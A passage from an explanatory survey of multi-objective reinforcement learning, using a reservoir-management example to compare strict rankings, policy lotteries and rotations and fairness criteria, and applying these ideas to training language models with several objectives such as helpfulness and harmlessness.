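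More recently, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, trained a language model to put correct answers before good reasoning, and good reasoning before brevity. Each of the model's answers goes to a specialist teacher for the first objective on which it falls short. The method then removes any part of that teacher's correction that conflicts with the teacher for a more important objective. With four teachers, the model kept about 90% of the specialists' gain in accuracy, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Jang and colleagues present this as a practical rule and don't guarantee that it finds the best policy under the ranking.

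Strict order is easiest to defend here. Under a weighted sum, enough small conveniences can always outweigh a flood, and whoever sets the weights can't foresee every combination of outcomes. Putting flood safety first rules out that trade-off. A ranking is also short enough for the public to read and dispute, and it doesn't change if an objective is measured in different units, such as half-weeks instead of weeks. It also lets a designer ask for as much safety as possible without knowing how much is attainable.

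A ranking of claims can still favour particular people. If only the town lies on the flood plain, ranking flood safety first gives the town priority over other stakeholders. A reviewer can check for this by swapping the order of two claims and seeing whose returns change.

Pursuing the top-ranked objective can also make the others impossible to meet. The surest way to prevent floods is to keep the lake almost empty, which would ruin the fishers. The designer can solve this by setting a threshold for flood risk, below which the next objective starts to count. Choosing that threshold is also a trade-off, but an engineer can explain what it means and the town can debate it.

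## Randomising between policies

An operator who ranks the stakeholders in strict order runs one party's favourite policy every season. The operator could instead rotate through several policies or pick one at random each season. Neither requires new training, because the policies already exist.

### Lotteries and rotations

In a lottery, the operator draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls this a mixture policy and takes the idea from a 2009 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev. If policy $\pi_k$ has probability $p_k$, the expected returns are a weighted average:

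$$\mathbf{V}^{\text{mix}} = \sum_k p_k \mathbf{V}^{\pi_k}, \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

Ordinary training with weighted sums can produce the policies. The formula assumes that the choice of policy in one episode does not affect the next episode. If P leaves the lake low in autumn, running Q the next season may give the town less than 9.

A lottery over undominated policies can itself be dominated. According to the survey, a lottery should therefore mix only policies that are neighbours on the front, as P, Q and S are in the reservoir example.

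A rotation replaces the draw with a schedule. Running P, Q, S, Q and P in a five-season cycle gives the farmers an average of 5, the town 4.6 and the fishers 4.8. The parties can plan ahead, and nobody has a long run of unfavourable policies. By contrast, under a lottery that picks P with probability 0.38, the town has about a 5% chance of getting P three seasons in a row.

If later rewards count for less, alternating between actions favours the party rewarded first. In an example from the survey, one action gives two parties rewards of (3, 0), another gives (0, 3), and a third gives (1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, alternating between the first two actions gives a return of 15.8 to the party rewarded first and 14.2 to the other. Always choosing the third action gives each party only 10. Tossing a coin to decide who is rewarded first would give each party an expected return of 15.

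A schedule can also respond to the returns so far. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) describes steering, which combines fixed policies in proportions that vary over time. A simple version keeps a running average of the returns and picks the policy that best reduces the remaining shortfalls from a target. If the target is 4.79 for everyone at the reservoir and the first season uses P, this rule produces the five-season sequence above. Unlike a fixed schedule, it would give the town an extra turn after a drought. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) reports that two steering algorithms improved substantially on fixed deterministic policies.

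### One policy with random actions

A designer may prefer a single policy that randomises its actions. Building one by averaging the action probabilities of the policies in the lottery generally gives different returns from the lottery.

Suppose an operator makes one decision in winter and one in spring. Plan A stores water and then releases it, which is worth 8 to the farmers and 2 to the town. Plan B releases water and then holds what is left, which is worth 2 to the farmers and 8 to the town. If the operator tosses a fair coin once, before winter, to choose the plan, each group gets an average of 5. If the operator instead tosses a new coin at each decision, half of all years combine the winter decision of one plan with the spring decision of the other. Storing and then holding floods the valley, and releasing twice empties the lake. If both outcomes are worth 0 to everyone, the averages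 drop to 2.5.

The mistake is to give B's spring rule half the say when the lake is full, although B never reaches spring with a full lake. Each policy should count in proportion to how often it visits the state. The occupancy measure $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$, the discounted number of visits to each state and action, provides the right proportions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, \mu^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\sum_k p_k \sum_{a'} \mu^{\pi_k}(s,a')}$$

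With this formula, the single policy always releases water in spring if the lake is full and always holds it if the lake is low. Only the winter decision remains random, and both averages return to 5.

The probabilities also change when both policies visit the same state. Take the earlier lake that starts full, with $\gamma = 0.5$, where each release is worth 3 to the farmers and each hold is worth 3 to the fishers. One policy releases water whenever the lake is full and lets it refill when it is low, which gives 4/3 discounted visits to the full lake. Another always holds, which gives 2. In an even lottery, the first policy contributes 2/3 of a visit to the full lake and the second contributes 1, so the equivalent policy releases there with probability (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4. Releasing with probability 0.5 would give the farmers 2.4 instead of the lottery's 2, and the fishers 3.6 instead of 4.

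Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected returns for every reward function. They also show how to turn a random choice in one state into a lottery. Each action's probability is divided by the expected number of visits to the state under the policy that always takes that action, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At the lake, 0.4 ÷ (4/3) and 0.6 ÷ 2 are both 0.3, which gives the even lottery again.

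A lottery over policies and a single policy can have the same expected returns but produce different outcomes in individual episodes. Under the lake's lottery, the farmers get no water in half of the runs, whereas under the equivalent single policy, each run eventually includes a release with probability one. A designer who scores each episode separately therefore has to compare the lottery with the single policy.

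### How many policies a lottery needs

With $d$ stakeholders, any point on the front can be reached by randomising between at most $d$ deterministic policies. This is because the front lies on the surface of the attainable set, as Li and colleagues show, and each flat face of that surface has at most $d-1$ dimensions.

If a lottery uses more than $d$ corners of one face, the designer can shift probability between the policies without changing anyone's return, because keeping the returns and the total probability fixed imposes at most $d$ independent conditions. The designer can keep shifting until one policy's probability reaches zero, drop that policy, and repeat until at most $d$ remain. This is Carathéodory's theorem applied to a face. At the reservoir, a point inside the triangle PQS needs all three plans, and a point on an edge needs two.

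Denardo and colleagues also find that $K+1$ deterministic policies are enough when $K$ returns have floors. These policies can be listed so that each differs from the next in only one state, which should make them easier to compare. But some policies on the list may have a probability of zero. In one of the paper's examples, the only two policies with positive probability differ in both of the problem's states.

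This limit makes testing practical. With twenty stakeholders, the front may contain thousands of deterministic policies, but a chosen lottery never needs more than twenty of them.

### The lottery that is best for the worst-off

To maximise the lowest expected return at the reservoir, give every stakeholder the same expected return using P, Q and S. Their probabilities $p$, $q$ and $s$ must satisfy

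$$10p + q + 3s = p + 9q + 3s = 4p + 4q + 8s, \qquad p + q + s = 1$$

The solution is $p = 40/106$, $q = 45/106$ and $s = 21/106$, which gives every stakeholder an expected return of 254/53, or about 4.79. No lottery can give all of them more. Under weights of (16, 18, 19), no plan scores more than 254, and because the weights add up to 53, giving every stakeholder more than 254/53 would require a score above 254.

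| Plan | Probability | Farmers | Town | Fishers | Lowest return in a season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38% | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Q | 42% | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 20% | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Lottery, on average | | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 1.40 |
| R every season | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lottery gives every stakeholder a higher expected return than R, but in four of every five seasons someone gets only 1. Scoring the average returns gives 4.79, while scoring each season gives 1.40. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) applies this distinction to the costs of the worst-off person.

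The gap can be much larger. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example about envy-freeness, which means that nobody would prefer someone else's share. One allocation is envy-free in expectation, but its outcome is envy-free with probability only 0.0099. Another has an envy-free outcome with probability 0.99, even though it is not envy-free in expectation.

The lottery also depends on the units, because equalising returns assumes a common scale. If the town reports in half-weeks, Q's probability falls from 42% to 13%, and the town's expected return falls from 4.79 weeks to 2.89. A lottery that gives each stakeholder's favourite plan a one-third chance has the same probabilities whatever units anyone uses. Its expected returns are about (4.67, 4.33, 5.33) in the original units.

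*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests whether a random policy is in the "ex-ante core". A lottery is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of the probability to raise one member's expected return without lowering another's. At the reservoir, each stakeholder controls a third of the probability. The town could use its third to run Q and get an expected return of 3. P gives it only 1, so P fails the test. The worst-off lottery passes for every group. R fails because all three stakeholders together would prefer that lottery. The test assumes that a return of zero means the same lack of benefit for everyone.

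### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether giving someone a chance has value if that person then loses. Harsanyi set out the standard utilitarian position in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that individuals and society follow the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

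Such a society gains nothing from a lottery over equally good options. With weights of (16, 18, 19), running P every season and the lottery that gives everyone 4.79 both score 254, so the town's chance of a good season does not raise the score.

Diamond (1967) objected to this conclusion in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible item, so giving it to either is equally good for society. By the independence axiom, tossing a coin must then be exactly as good as handing it to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He accepted independence for an individual's choices but rejected it for society's, where the way people reach a decision can matter too.

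A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the utilities should already include the practical benefits of a toss, such as preventing favouritism. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, gives a formal reply by including procedural fairness in the description of the outcome. "The first person wins a fair toss" and "an official picks the first person" are then different outcomes, and a Harsanyi-type welfare function can prefer the toss. This preserves the axioms, but the designer now has to measure how much each stakeholder cares about the procedure and add it to the rewards.

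If a fair toss is better than giving the item to the first person, the loser could ask for another toss, and then another. The natural answer is that the loser has already had a fair chance. A system that accepts this answer must remember that the draw took place, so its decisions depend on more than the current state of the lake.

Another objection to randomising concerns the outcome of each episode. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) compare an even lottery between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They prefer the second policy because every episode of the lottery has a Nash welfare of zero.

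Scoring outcomes does not explain why Diamond's toss seems fair, though. Someone goes without the item, so the lowest return is zero with or without the toss. A designer who wants fair chances and fair outcomes needs to measure both. Research on dividing goods often combines exact guarantees in expectation with weaker guarantees for every outcome, as *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* describes. At the reservoir, the operator could run R in half of all seasons and use the worst-off lottery in the rest. Everyone's expected return would be 4.40, and the lowest return in a season would average 2.70.

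Fair chances are easiest to defend when the decision recurs, the stakes are small and good seasons can make up for bad ones. Even then, the stakeholder who does worst under the worst-off lottery averages about 2.36 a season over two seasons, and that average takes about 18 seasons to reach R's 4. Alternating between P and Q gives everyone an average of at least 4 after two seasons. A rotation may therefore suit farmers with grain stores, but the town cannot save up good weeks, so it has reason to prefer R even over a long period.

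When a decision is made once and cannot be reversed, such as where to build a permanent channel, the party that loses a lottery gets no later turn. An acceptable compromise like R is therefore usually better than a lottery. If every option gives one party everything, no compromise exists, and a lottery may be the only way to give the others a chance.

### Evidence from experiments

Fan and colleagues tested rotation as a baseline on two simulated tasks. They trained one policy for each objective and switched to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the taxi task, a driver serves several routes but can carry only one passenger at a time. The best interval was 227 steps, or about 44 switches in each 10,000-step episode. Over 50 runs, rotation came close to their own algorithm on Nash welfare. The best weighted sum had the highest total return of any method but neglected some routes, as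 did every other choice of weights.

Rotation did less well when the system had to gather gold, gems and swords that appeared at random places. Its total was close to that of the leading algorithm, but its Nash welfare was poor, because a policy that specialises in gold leaves nearby gems uncollected. Rotation therefore works best when the system has to serve the parties one at a time anyway. The test also put rotation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it used only the best policy for each objective and no compromise policies.

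Their own algorithm, like the Gini method with memory, also keeps track of what each user has already received. Fan and colleagues show with an example that this memory can matter more than randomness. One of $n$ users, chosen by chance, receives 1, and the system then gives 1 to all users but one. Without memory, it leaves out the user who already has 1 with probability $1/n$, so with ten users its expected Nash welfare is 0.1, however it randomises. A system with memory can always reach 1. However, Fan and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare per episode in every problem, even when nothing happens by chance.

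Adding random actions can also improve a learned front. Siddique and colleagues tested the version of their Gini method that uses memory, both with and without random actions. Hypervolume was 24% higher with random actions on the species task and 20% higher on the resource task. On the advertising task, the difference was 1%, well within the variation between runs. Random actions also change exploration during training, so the gains may not come only from randomness in the final policies.

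*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) tests when randomness widens the range of trade-offs between profit and fairness. The data cover single yes-or-no decisions in lending, hiring and sepsis care, so the study provides little evidence about long sequences of actions. A fixed policy approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Under a random policy, the probability of approval rises with the score, changing gradually around the cut-off. The table shows hypervolume on a scale from 0 to 1, for fixed policies and then random ones, when all groups face the same rule.

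| Data | Equality between groups, training data | Equality between groups, new data | Return of worst-off group, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.48 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.25 → 0.47 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| German Credit | 0.18 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Home Credit | 0.02 → 0.31 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Sepsis care | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.89 → 0.91 |

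Random policies filled gaps between the fixed ones, mostly when fairness meant equality. Mixing two policies that favour opposite groups can cancel out their biases, as it does with P and Q for the farmers and the town. The worst-off group gained almost nothing from randomising. According to Gupta and colleagues' theory, randomising helps that group only when the decision-maker's gains and losses differ greatly in size and its interests conflict with at least one group's.

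The German Credit result also shows why testing on new data matters, since the front nearly doubled in size on the training data but grew by only 0.02 on the test data. A separate fixed cut-off for each group reached 0.63 there without any randomness, though treating groups differently may be illegal. Lotteries in that study partly substitute for this more direct remedy.

### Accountability and safety

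Gupta and colleagues say that random decisions must be clearly communicated and auditable, and that the use of chance must be justified. They suggest randomising only when the system is uncertain. A clearly qualified borrower would then not lose a loan by bad luck, but two borrowers with the same borderline score could still get different answers. In one of their German Credit policies, decisions are almost deterministic for one group and much more random for the other. A reviewer should check how random the decisions are for each group, as well as how often each group is approved.

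A lottery at the start of a season is easier to explain than random actions throughout it. The operator can publish the probabilities, hold the draw in public and record the result. A public draw stops the operator from quietly drawing again until a preferred plan comes up. After the draw, the gate settings follow a fixed rule that a reviewer can replay. With random actions, the reviewer needs a record of every draw to tell bad luck from a fault or tampering.

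A lottery also makes safety testing simpler, because each policy runs from start to finish and engineers can test it on its own. A policy that randomises its actions can produce sequences that none of the original policies would, including dangerous ones that are too rare to affect the average. Mid-season rotation has a similar weakness, because Q may take over at a lake level that was absent from its training. Engineers should test these handovers, or switch only when both policies can handle the lake's condition.

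Randomising between policies does not make an unsafe policy acceptable. If one plan could breach the dam, even a 1% chance of choosing it exposes the town to that risk. The operator should remove such plans before setting any probabilities, and then ask the parties whether they accept the possibility of losing the draw.

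## Applying these methods to language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the user's prompt and the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Designers usually treat the whole answer as one decision and give it one score per objective. The objectives are typically qualities of the answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the stakeholders are the people who use the model or are affected by its answers.

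### Why one reward model averages people

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe its stages:

1. Train a general language model to imitate good answers.
2. Show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict which answer they prefer.
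3. Train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of stage 1.

If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the probability that someone prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$\Pr(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

The formula has a single $r$ for all raters. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. The best fit is a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, the same as if every rater were slightly unsure. Stage 3 then magnifies the gap. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If $\beta = 0.1$ and both answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives answer A 98% of the time. *Position*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, cites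 evidence that standard training may narrow the range of views that a model's answers reflect.

Part of the disagreement between annotators is about how to weigh qualities against each other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to compare answers either overall or separately for helpfulness and safety. The workers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall comparison, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Even on the separate questions, about a third of the judgements conflicted, so a reward model trained only on the safety comparisons still averages over people who disagree about what is safe.

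### Blending separately trained models

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one model per objective and average the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a network behaves.

1. Make one copy of the same fine-tuned model for each objective.
2. Train each copy on its own reward only, which gives parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
3. Choose proportions $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and build a new model with parameters $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$.
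4. Try several sets of proportions on sample prompts and keep the one the user likes best.

The blend is a single new model, unlike a lottery, which runs one of the original models each time. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the blend scores at least as well on every reward as a lottery with the same proportions. The hypothesis depends on the original models starting from the same pretrained model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

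They prove that blending is optimal if every reward falls off quadratically around its own best parameters, at the same rate in all directions:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$$

For a user who puts weights $\mu_i$ on the rewards, the best parameters are then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i \theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i}$$

The best blend of the two sets of parameters has different proportions from the user's weights. If the second reward falls off four times as steeply as the first, the best blend for equal weights is 20:80. A user who sets the control to the middle gets a 50:50 blend, which may be far from the best model for those weights.

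Li and colleagues object that the quadratic condition is highly restrictive and does not hold for decision problems in general. Rame and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a smooth reward is roughly quadratic over short distances, and fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. Whether the quadratic approximation is close enough has to be tested case by case.

Rame and colleagues tested blending on LLaMA-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. They compared it with a series of models, each trained directly on a different weighted sum of the two rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Blending did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), and it needed two training runs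 instead of many.

Rame and colleagues also blended four assistants, but all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so there was little conflict to resolve. Blending did worse in image generation when one of the rewards was inversely related to image quality, and they expect poor results when rewards are completely opposed. This is a serious weakness for serving many stakeholders, because their opposed interests are the main reason to keep the rewards separate.

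Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested blending on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, an older open model. They trained models at six weightings of the two objectives, then blended them to try to match models trained directly at weightings in between. The table gives the blended models' average difference in score from the directly trained ones.

| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmfulness |
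|---|---|---|
| Blend the two nearest of six models | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Use the nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Use the nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |

Blending came closest overall but was far off on helpfulness when that objective had a weight of 0.9. The test was also easier than the original recipe, because it blended models with similar weights instead of models trained on one objective each. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend direct training when the exact behaviour matters.

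### Giving the model the trade-off as an input

A single model can also learn many trade-offs at once, as the conditioned networks that control robots do. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) developed a general version of this approach for language models in *Conditional Language Policy*.

1. Draw a set of weights for the objectives.
2. Give the weights to the model, either in the prompt or by letting them change its parameters.
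3. Let the model write answers, score each one on every objective, and add the scores using the same weights.
4. Update the model and repeat with new weights.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the user supplies the weights after training, and the method feeds them into the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to each other. Wang and colleagues' models dominated those from existing methods on two summarization datasets.

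He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights at the start of the prompt and add a penalty when the average rewards differ from the weights by more than a set amount. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card and report better control and a higher hypervolume than blending. However, the penalty treats the weights as target scores, so a model with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 can be penalized for scoring 0.9 on the first objective, even if its score on the second doesn't fall. The method therefore needs rewards on a suitable scale.

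The newest method here, LambdaMix, combines blending with conditioned training. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) freeze the original model and add an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) for each objective. The user's weights determine how much of each adapter goes into the model. During training, the same weights determine how much each reward counts, so the adapters learn from answers they produced together. A rewarded soup instead trains its models separately and blends them afterward.

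Karouzos and Aletras tested three pairs of objectives: being helpful and being harmless; solving maths problems correctly and following formatting instructions; and preserving a comment's wording and removing clues about its author. They compared their method with others that included prompt conditioning, blending, sets of five separately trained models, and a router that chooses between expert adapters. The table compares the methods by hypervolume, where higher is better.

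| Task | Base model | LambdaMix | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 (prompt conditioning) |
| Maths and instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.695 (five separate models) |
| Maths and instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.830 (five separate models) |
| Maths and instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.558 (router) |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.429 (router) |
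| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.441 (five separate models) |

LambdaMix normally rescales each reward by how much it varies among answers to the same prompt. Without this rescaling, it scored 0.438 and 0.455 on the rewriting task and outperformed every other method tested. But rescaling helped on the helpfulness test for all four base models, so a designer would have to try both versions on each new task.

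LambdaMix needed one training run with 32,000 sample answers, while training five separate models took five runs and 160,000 answers and offered only five trade-offs.

As with the hopping robot, a high hypervolume does not show that the user's control works. Karouzos and Aletras trained a version only on equal weights and then varied the weights during testing. Its hypervolume was 0.820, or 94% of the full method's. But moving the control from one end to the other changed average helpfulness by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.93 for the full method.

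When the control does work, its effect can be large. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 95% and lowered obedience to the instructions from 98% to 75%. These are averages, and a single answer can change in the opposite direction. In an example about manipulative marketing, harmlessness scored 7.8 when it had no weight, 5.8 at equal weights and 10.6 when it had all the weight.

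### Setting a limit on harm

When helpfulness and harmlessness are combined in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any harm. Dai and colleagues instead maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
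2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and also learns to put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.
3. The language model learns to maximise average reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps average cost below the limit.
4. Researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add them to the data and repeat the process.

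After three rounds of fine-tuning Alpaca-7B, the share of answers to the test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100), and none did as well as the model trained with the multiplier. The experiment shows that the multiplier avoids a search for the right weight, but a well-chosen fixed weight might have worked too, since they tested nothing between 2 and 5.

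They originally aimed to keep every answer below the limit, but applied the limit to the average instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer will meet it. As with the average floors at the reservoir, a model can therefore pass even if some of its answers do serious harm.

Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to the average. They train the model against a stricter limit than the real one, then test it on prompts that they held back. With $m$ test prompts, average cost $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

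$$\bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of approving a model that exceeds it, and $t$ comes from a standard statistical table. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and $\delta$ is 5%. With 1,000 prompts the left side is about 0.004, so the model fails. With 2,000 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, it is about −0.03, so the model passes. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the designer can go back to the original one.

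Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. But the guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about one in seven answers when judging whether they were safe. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged but could make a passing model fail, so someone has to calibrate the limit before the guarantee means anything.

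*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to every version of the model that raters see while giving feedback, which matters if the model's outputs could harm them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

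### Moving the choice to the time of use

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, makes the general case for this kind of control. It argues that retraining a large model for every set of preferences is infeasible, so training should produce reusable representations of the objectives and safety limits, and people should set the trade-off when they use the model. The paper separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that must stay fixed.

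Some methods already work this way without retraining the language model. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of each objective's value to steer the choice of words. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) makes the safety rules adjustable instead of training one set of principles into a model for everyone, so a crime novelist and a primary school could use the same model under different rules.

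Researchers who build such controls have raised problems with them. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users can turn down the weight on harmlessness, and they recommend testing all available settings and restricting some. The position paper's fixed constraints would prevent this only if harm is one of them, which someone other than the user has to decide. Tsoi and Dönmez describe choosing which trade-offs to offer as a question of governance.

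They also show that some controls would not offer a real trade-off. In data rated by people, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weight. The more helpful answer was the longer one in 77.4% of pairs, and the weight given to helpfulness over brevity made a real difference. A designer can easily measure how often two goals conflict before training, and offer a control only where they conflict often.

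The measurement was less reliable for data rated by GPT-4. Ratings for helpfulness and truthfulness disagreed in only 19.2% of pairs, yet no weight improved both. Many of the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from how the models generated text. This means the same weight can have different effects in two versions of a model, and a user can't tell from the number alone.

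### Personal settings, shared answers and small groups

If the farmers, the town and the fishers each ask a language model to draft next season's release plan, each can choose the weights and get a draft they like, but the dam can follow only one plan. Likewise, a public agency can give only one official answer to a question, and a model can follow only one rule about which requests it must refuse. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could choose among the trained policies by consultation or a vote, but they note that this takes time and has the usual problems of voting.

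Most of these methods also reintroduce scalarization, because they take weights and maximise a weighted sum. The penalty for moving away from the starting model at least determines how the policy divides probability among tied plans, such as P, Q and S under weights of (16, 18, 19). If all five plans start with equal probabilities, the best policy gives P, Q and S equal probabilities and gives R and T small ones.

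Rescaling the rewards does not remove the problem of units. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0, 1, 0 and 1 on helpfulness, and 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 1 on harmlessness. If the designer divides each reward by its standard deviation, as LambdaMix does, the gap of 0.02 in harmlessness becomes 2, while the gap in helpfulness between a useless answer and a perfect one becomes 1.73. At equal weights, the tiny difference in harmlessness then counts for more than the full difference in helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras suggest this effect is one reason rescaling sometimes worsened their results.

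*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that prioritises whichever objective is doing worst as the model generates text, so it needs no weights or other information about the user. Like any rule that maximises the smallest value, it requires values to be comparable across objectives.

In all the experiments above, the objectives are qualities of an answer, not the interests of particular groups of people. Training a separate reward model for each group would require preference data from that group. Even on a single question, 50 comparisons that split 60:40 have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so most of the group could actually prefer the other answer. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin is about 3 points. A reward model has to predict preferences across many prompts, so a small group's model may reflect chance as much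 as the group's views, and training a language model with it would then magnify the errors.

The PRISM dataset, which Vamplew and colleagues consider a major step forward, comes closer to what such models would need. It links ratings of answers to information about the raters, and records how much each rater cares about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. A designer could use it to build a personal utility function for each rater. But the conversations are all in English and the raters are online workers, so people who speak other languages or rarely go online would still have little influence on the rewards.

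## Choosing one policy from the set

The dam can follow only one plan or one lottery, so someone has to choose from the remaining policies. Without lotteries, these are P, Q, R and S. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that support this step. The decision-maker may be one person with a mandate, a committee of stakeholders, or a political body such as a city council. The review also cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose. That is a reason to show people actual plans before asking how they weigh harvest against drinking water.

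### One accountable official

Giving the choice to one official is quick, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But the official has to understand the options, and a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of undominated policies. A common display, the parallel coordinates plot, has one vertical axis per objective and one line per policy, so it is hard to read with hundreds of policies. Plotting the objectives in pairs takes 3 plots for 3 objectives but 45 for 10, and the official has to find the same policy in each one.

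Two water policies can also have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by behaviour as well as returns. They run each policy 50 times and record the five states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the best and worst actions' estimated returns. An algorithm then searches for groupings that fit both the returns and these states.

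In one study of 12 policies for a simulated car on a motorway, grouping the policies by returns and grouping them by behaviour gave results that usually matched no better than chance. Three fast policies had similar returns, but videos showed that two overtook freely while the third kept far behind the car in front. An official who saw only the returns would have missed this difference.

For officials without technical training, Osika and colleagues suggest showing one representative policy per group. This shortens the list but hides options. Their method puts at least two policies in every group, so an official choosing among the four reservoir plans would see at most two. R and S have the closest returns. If they share a group and S represents it, the official never sees R. Five states from 50 runs can also miss rare events, since a flood that happens once in 200 seasons has only a 22%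 chance of appearing in 50 runs.

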